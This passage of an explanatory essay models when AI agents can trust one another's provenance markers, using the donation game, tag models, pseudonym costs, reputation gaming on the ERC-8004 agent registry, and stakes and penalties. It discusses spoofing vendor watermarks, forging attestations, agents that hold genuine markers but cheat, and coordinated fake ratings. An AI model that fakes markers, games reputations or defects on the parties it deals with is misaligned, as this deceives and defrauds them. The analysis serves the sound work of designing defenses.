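The operator of a buying agent can reduce this risk by hiding the merchant's marker from the language model that negotiates the price. Ordinary software can check the marker, decide whether to go ahead, and identify the other party to the model only as a merchant. The merchant's agent could still state in its messages which model it runs on, so the software would have to remove such claims before the negotiating model reads them.

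## How much faking conditional cooperation can tolerate

No check on a marker is perfect, but conditional cooperation can survive a few successful fakes. The donation game, a simple model that Traulsen and Nowak also used for their coloured tags, gives a rough idea of how many are too many. Two agents meet, and each decides whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. Genuine agents show a marker and help only partners whose marker passes their check. Fakers show a copy of the marker and never help.

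The check rejects a genuine marker with probability *m* and accepts a fake with probability *s*. A faker spends *k* per encounter on faking.

Suppose fakers are rare, so that almost every partner is genuine. A genuine agent passes its partner's check with probability 1 − *m* and then receives *b*. It accepts its partner just as often and then pays *c*, so on average it earns (1 − *m*)(*b* − *c*). A faker receives *b* with probability *s* and spends *k*. Genuine agents therefore do better if

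$$(1-m)(b-c) > s\,b - k.$$

If they do worse, operators who copy whatever earns the most will switch to faking.

If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *m* = 0.05, a genuine agent earns 1.9 per encounter. A faker earns 3*s* if faking is free, so *s* must stay below about 0.63 for genuine agents to earn more. If *s* is 0.8, a faker earns 2.4 before costs, so faking must cost more than 0.5 per encounter.

The limit of 0.63 assumes that help is worth three times its cost. If help that costs $1,000 is worth only $1,200, as in the laptop purchase, the limit for free fakes drops to about 0.16. A stricter check can still leave genuine agents better off than fakers, even if it turns away many genuine partners. With *b* back at 3, a check that cuts *s* from 0.8 to 0.4 but raises *m* from 0.05 to 0.3 gives genuine agents a payoff of 1.4 and fakers 1.2.

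These numbers are only illustrative. The inequality assumes that agents meet at random and only once, that the stakes never change, that showing a genuine marker uses no resources, that genuine agents always help partners they accept, and that fakers are rare. As fakers become more common, genuine agents waste more help on them, and fakers find fewer agents to exploit. If faking also uses no resources and *s* is 0.5, genuine agents do better than fakers only while fakers make up less than about 44% of the population. If *s* is 0.6, that share falls to 14%. A marker that works against a few fakers could therefore fail if one operator started thousands of them at once.

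### Spreading the cost of a fake

An attacker usually pays most of the cost of faking once, before the first encounter. If the attack costs *K* and the attacker uses it in *n* encounters, it costs *K*/*n* per encounter.

Suppose helping costs $1 and is worth $3. A faker who passes 80% of the time then earns less than a genuine agent only if faking costs more than $0.50 per encounter. Spoofing the green-list watermark took roughly $50 of queries. That is $5 per encounter over 10 encounters, which is enough to deter the attacker, but it falls to the $0.50 threshold over 100 encounters and to half a cent over 10,000. Equipment for forging attestations costs about $1,000, and a forged report passes every time until someone revokes the key. With *s* at 1, the threshold rises to $1.10, and the equipment's cost per encounter falls below that after about 900 encounters.

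Higher stakes make the attack pay off sooner. If helping costs $100 and is worth $300, the same $1,000 of equipment stops deterring the attack after nine encounters.

Revocation raises the attacker's cost per encounter by cutting *n*. If a vendor changed its watermark key every week, the attacker would have to buy new examples every week. An attacker with 40 encounters a week would pay $1.25 for each and earn less than a genuine agent, but one with 1,000 would pay 5 cents for each and earn more. Revoking an attestation key raises the cost less, because the attacker keeps the equipment and needs only another processor to extract a key from.

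A faker has a harder time spreading its costs over many identities if each one requires a deposit. Suppose the deposit is $50, and the faker exploits 20 partners before somebody exposes it and it loses the deposit. That adds $2.50 to the cost of each encounter, and the faker has to pay another $50 for every new identity.

### A genuine marker on an unhelpful partner

Now suppose that a partner with a genuine marker helps only with probability *q*. An agent that has to go first, as the buying agent does when it pays, spends *c* and gets *b* back with probability *q*. On average this beats walking away only if

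$$q\,b > c.$$

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the partner must help more than a third of the time. In the laptop purchase, it must deliver more than five times in six.

Neither *m* nor *s* appears in this condition, so a better check can't make up for a low *q*. If *q* is 0.2, an agent that helps a partner with an unforgeable marker gives up 1 and gets back 0.6 on average. The agent might use the marker to decide whom to avoid, but it has no reason to trust anyone. In Affonso's games, GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. If those rates carried over to sales, proof that a merchant used GPT-5.3 wouldn't justify helping even at the generous stakes, and proof that it used Claude Opus 4.6 wouldn't justify paying for the laptop.

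Fakes further lower the odds of delivery, because a partner that passes the check may not be genuine. Suppose genuine sellers deliver 95% of the time and fakes never do, and the check rejects 5% of genuine sellers (*m* = 0.05) and accepts 80% of fakes (*s* = 0.8). If 90% of sellers are genuine, about 87% of those who pass the check will deliver, which is just enough to justify buying the laptop. If only 80% are genuine, the figure falls to 78% and the buyer should not buy. A check that accepted only 5% of fakes would raise it to 94%.

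The holder of a genuine marker can also stop helping. It saves *c* each time, passes the check as often as before and doesn't have to fake anything. In the first inequality, such a holder is a faker with *s* = 1 − *m* and *k* = 0, so the condition becomes (1 − *m*)(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *m*)*b*, which is never true. In one-off encounters, even an unforgeable marker can't protect cooperation from its own holders unless showing it commits them to help. The yeast protein commits its holders in this way, and so does an attested program that controls the payment. Other markers can protect cooperation only if cheaters lose something later as a result of cheating.

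### Secret handshakes

Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) describes how cooperation based on a signal begins and ends. In a population where everyone defects, a mutant appears that can send a signal, which Robson called a secret handshake, without lowering its payoff. It cooperates with agents that send the signal and defects against those that don't, so they can't exploit it. Agents with the handshake get higher payoffs than the rest and spread. But if each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma only once, the improvement is temporary, because a later mutant can give the handshake and defect. The copy is perfect and sending it doesn't lower the mutant's payoff, so *s* is 1 and *k* is 0, and no benefit is large enough to satisfy the inequality. For the repeated game, however, Robson concluded that cooperation seems "ultimately inevitable".

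*Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, by Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya, assumes that sending the signal lowers an agent's payoff. Cooperation still breaks down, but it keeps coming back, and it occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become extremely rare. This is likely because once every agent that sends the signal defects, sending it brings no benefit, so agents that stop sending it do better. Cooperators can then use it again.

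Cooperators can also move to a new signal, and in the tag model of Traulsen and Nowak the outcome depends on who moves faster. Let *u* be the rate at which agents change their behaviour but keep their tag, and *v* the rate at which they change both. Cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if

$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{2u}{v}.$$

When the recipient of help gains three times what the helper gives up, conditional cooperation can tolerate cheats only if they appear under the current tag less often than agents change tag and behaviour together. If cheats appear ten times as often as these joint changes, the recipient must gain more than 21 times what the helper gives up. These limits hold for large populations in which changes are rare and differences in earnings only weakly influence which agents others copy.

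Some tag models give more optimistic results because they leave out fakers. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, agents in a 2001 model by Riolo and co-authors have to help each other if their tags are close enough, so no agent can show the right tag and refuse. David Hales's 2000 model does allow defection, and cooperation thrives in it if there are enough tags, although the popular tags keep changing.

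### Repeated dealings and cheap names

If two agents may meet again, cheating can cost the cheat future help. Suppose that after each deal there is a probability *w* of another with the same partner, and that agents stop helping anyone who has failed to help them. Two agents that always help can expect 1/(1 − *w*) deals, each worth *b* − *c*. A cheat receives *b* once and nothing more. Helping pays better if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) exceeds *b*, which simplifies to

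$$w > \frac{c}{b}.$$

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives payoffs for repeated play that lead to the same condition. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a one-in-three chance of another deal (*w*) is enough, even if every fake passes the check. With the laptop's margin, *w* must exceed five in six, which means an average of more than six deals with the same partner, and few people buy that many laptops from one shop.

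The calculation assumes that a cheat is worse off after losing a partner. A cheat that finds a new victim straight away still earns *s·b* − *k* in every encounter, unless its new partners know from its reputation what it did to the old ones. *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2020) shows that reputation has exactly the same payoffs as repeated dealings. The condition therefore still applies, with *w* as the chance that the next partner knows the agent's record.

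*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that reputation promotes cooperation only when a proper social norm governs both how agents act and how they rate what others do. But an agent that turns away a genuine partner because of a faulty check may look just like one that cheats. With *m* at 0.05, an honest agent would wrongly turn away a genuine partner in one encounter out of 20.

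A more serious problem is that a cheat can leave its record behind by taking a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much this harms everyone else. Their players meet at random in a donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, see each other's complete records, and leave the game with probability *α* after each round. Nearly everyone cooperates if names are permanent, because players can refuse to help anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, but this threat no longer works if players can change names freely.

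Players could respond by never cooperating again after anyone has cheated. This would deter cheats, but a single malicious player, or one slip of the keyboard, would end all cooperation. A sturdier convention makes newcomers pay dues. A newcomer has to help established players, who often give nothing in return, so an established player who cheats and changes name has to pay the dues again. In a large population with few mistakes, the average payoff is

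$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

compared with 1 for full cooperation. If players stay for ten rounds on average, they lose about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better, so as long as names are free, honest newcomers have to pay for the cheats.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poorer honest players. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single name that they can't replace. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players then know that the person has only one such name, but not who the person is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly proposes linking each AI agent to a verified person and letting others see when several agents belong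 to the same person.

ERC-8004, a large system for AI agents, has no such limit. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers ratings from three blockchains up to mid-May. Among agents rated on what looked like a scale of 0 to 100, one extra top rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90. Adding that rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base, a cheaper blockchain. The typical agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of the rating.

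Faking seems to be common there too. On Base, 90.6% of reviewers shared an original source of funds with other reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues treat as a sign of coordination. Without those reviewers, 86.8% of rated agents would have no ratings. Shared funding isn't proof, since strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange, but the reviewers also tended to give the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another. The researchers recommend that changing a score should cost more when more value depends on it. Until it does, buyers can limit their risk by capping payments. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score alone doesn't limit how much a buying agent might pay because of it.

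### Penalties

Suppose that each time an agent takes help without returning it, it has a probability *p* of losing a penalty *F*. An agent with a genuine marker saves *c* by not helping, so it does better by returning help if *pF* exceeds *c*. With *c* = 1 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, *F* must be more than 10. A penalty of that size also deters fakers, because it reduces a faker's expected payoff to less than *s*(*b* − *c*). This is less than a genuine agent can expect, as long as the check accepts fakes no more often than genuine markers.

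In practice the penalty usually comes out of a stake, money that the agent has put up in advance. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of agents, considers a case in which a cheating agent has an 80.5% chance of being caught and loses only a third of its stake if it is. The stake then has to be about 3.8 times what the agent could gain by cheating, or 4.8 times under more pessimistic assumptions about detection.

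An agent with a good reputation may still need a stake. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which a better reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. The paper's simulations assume that an honest agent keeps 6% of the money it handles in each period, while a cheat can steal 70% and start again. Suppose reputations change slowly and the agent values next period's money at 90% of this period's. Its future fees are then worth 60% of the money it currently handles, less than the 70% it could steal, so cheating becomes more tempting as its reputation grows. If it values next period's money at 95%, the fees are worth 120%, and cheating becomes less tempting as its reputation grows.

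In the first case, a stake of more than 10% of the money handled would reverse the effect if tying up the stake cost nothing. But tying it up costs honest agents money in every period. Gatta and colleagues suggest that a market could reduce this cost by paying interest on the stake.

A penalty deters only if it reaches the agent that cheated. When a thief signs with a stolen key or a spoofer copies a vendor's watermark, a fine attached to the marker is charged to the marker's rightful owner instead of the faker. Having the seller put up a deposit attached to the order avoids this problem.
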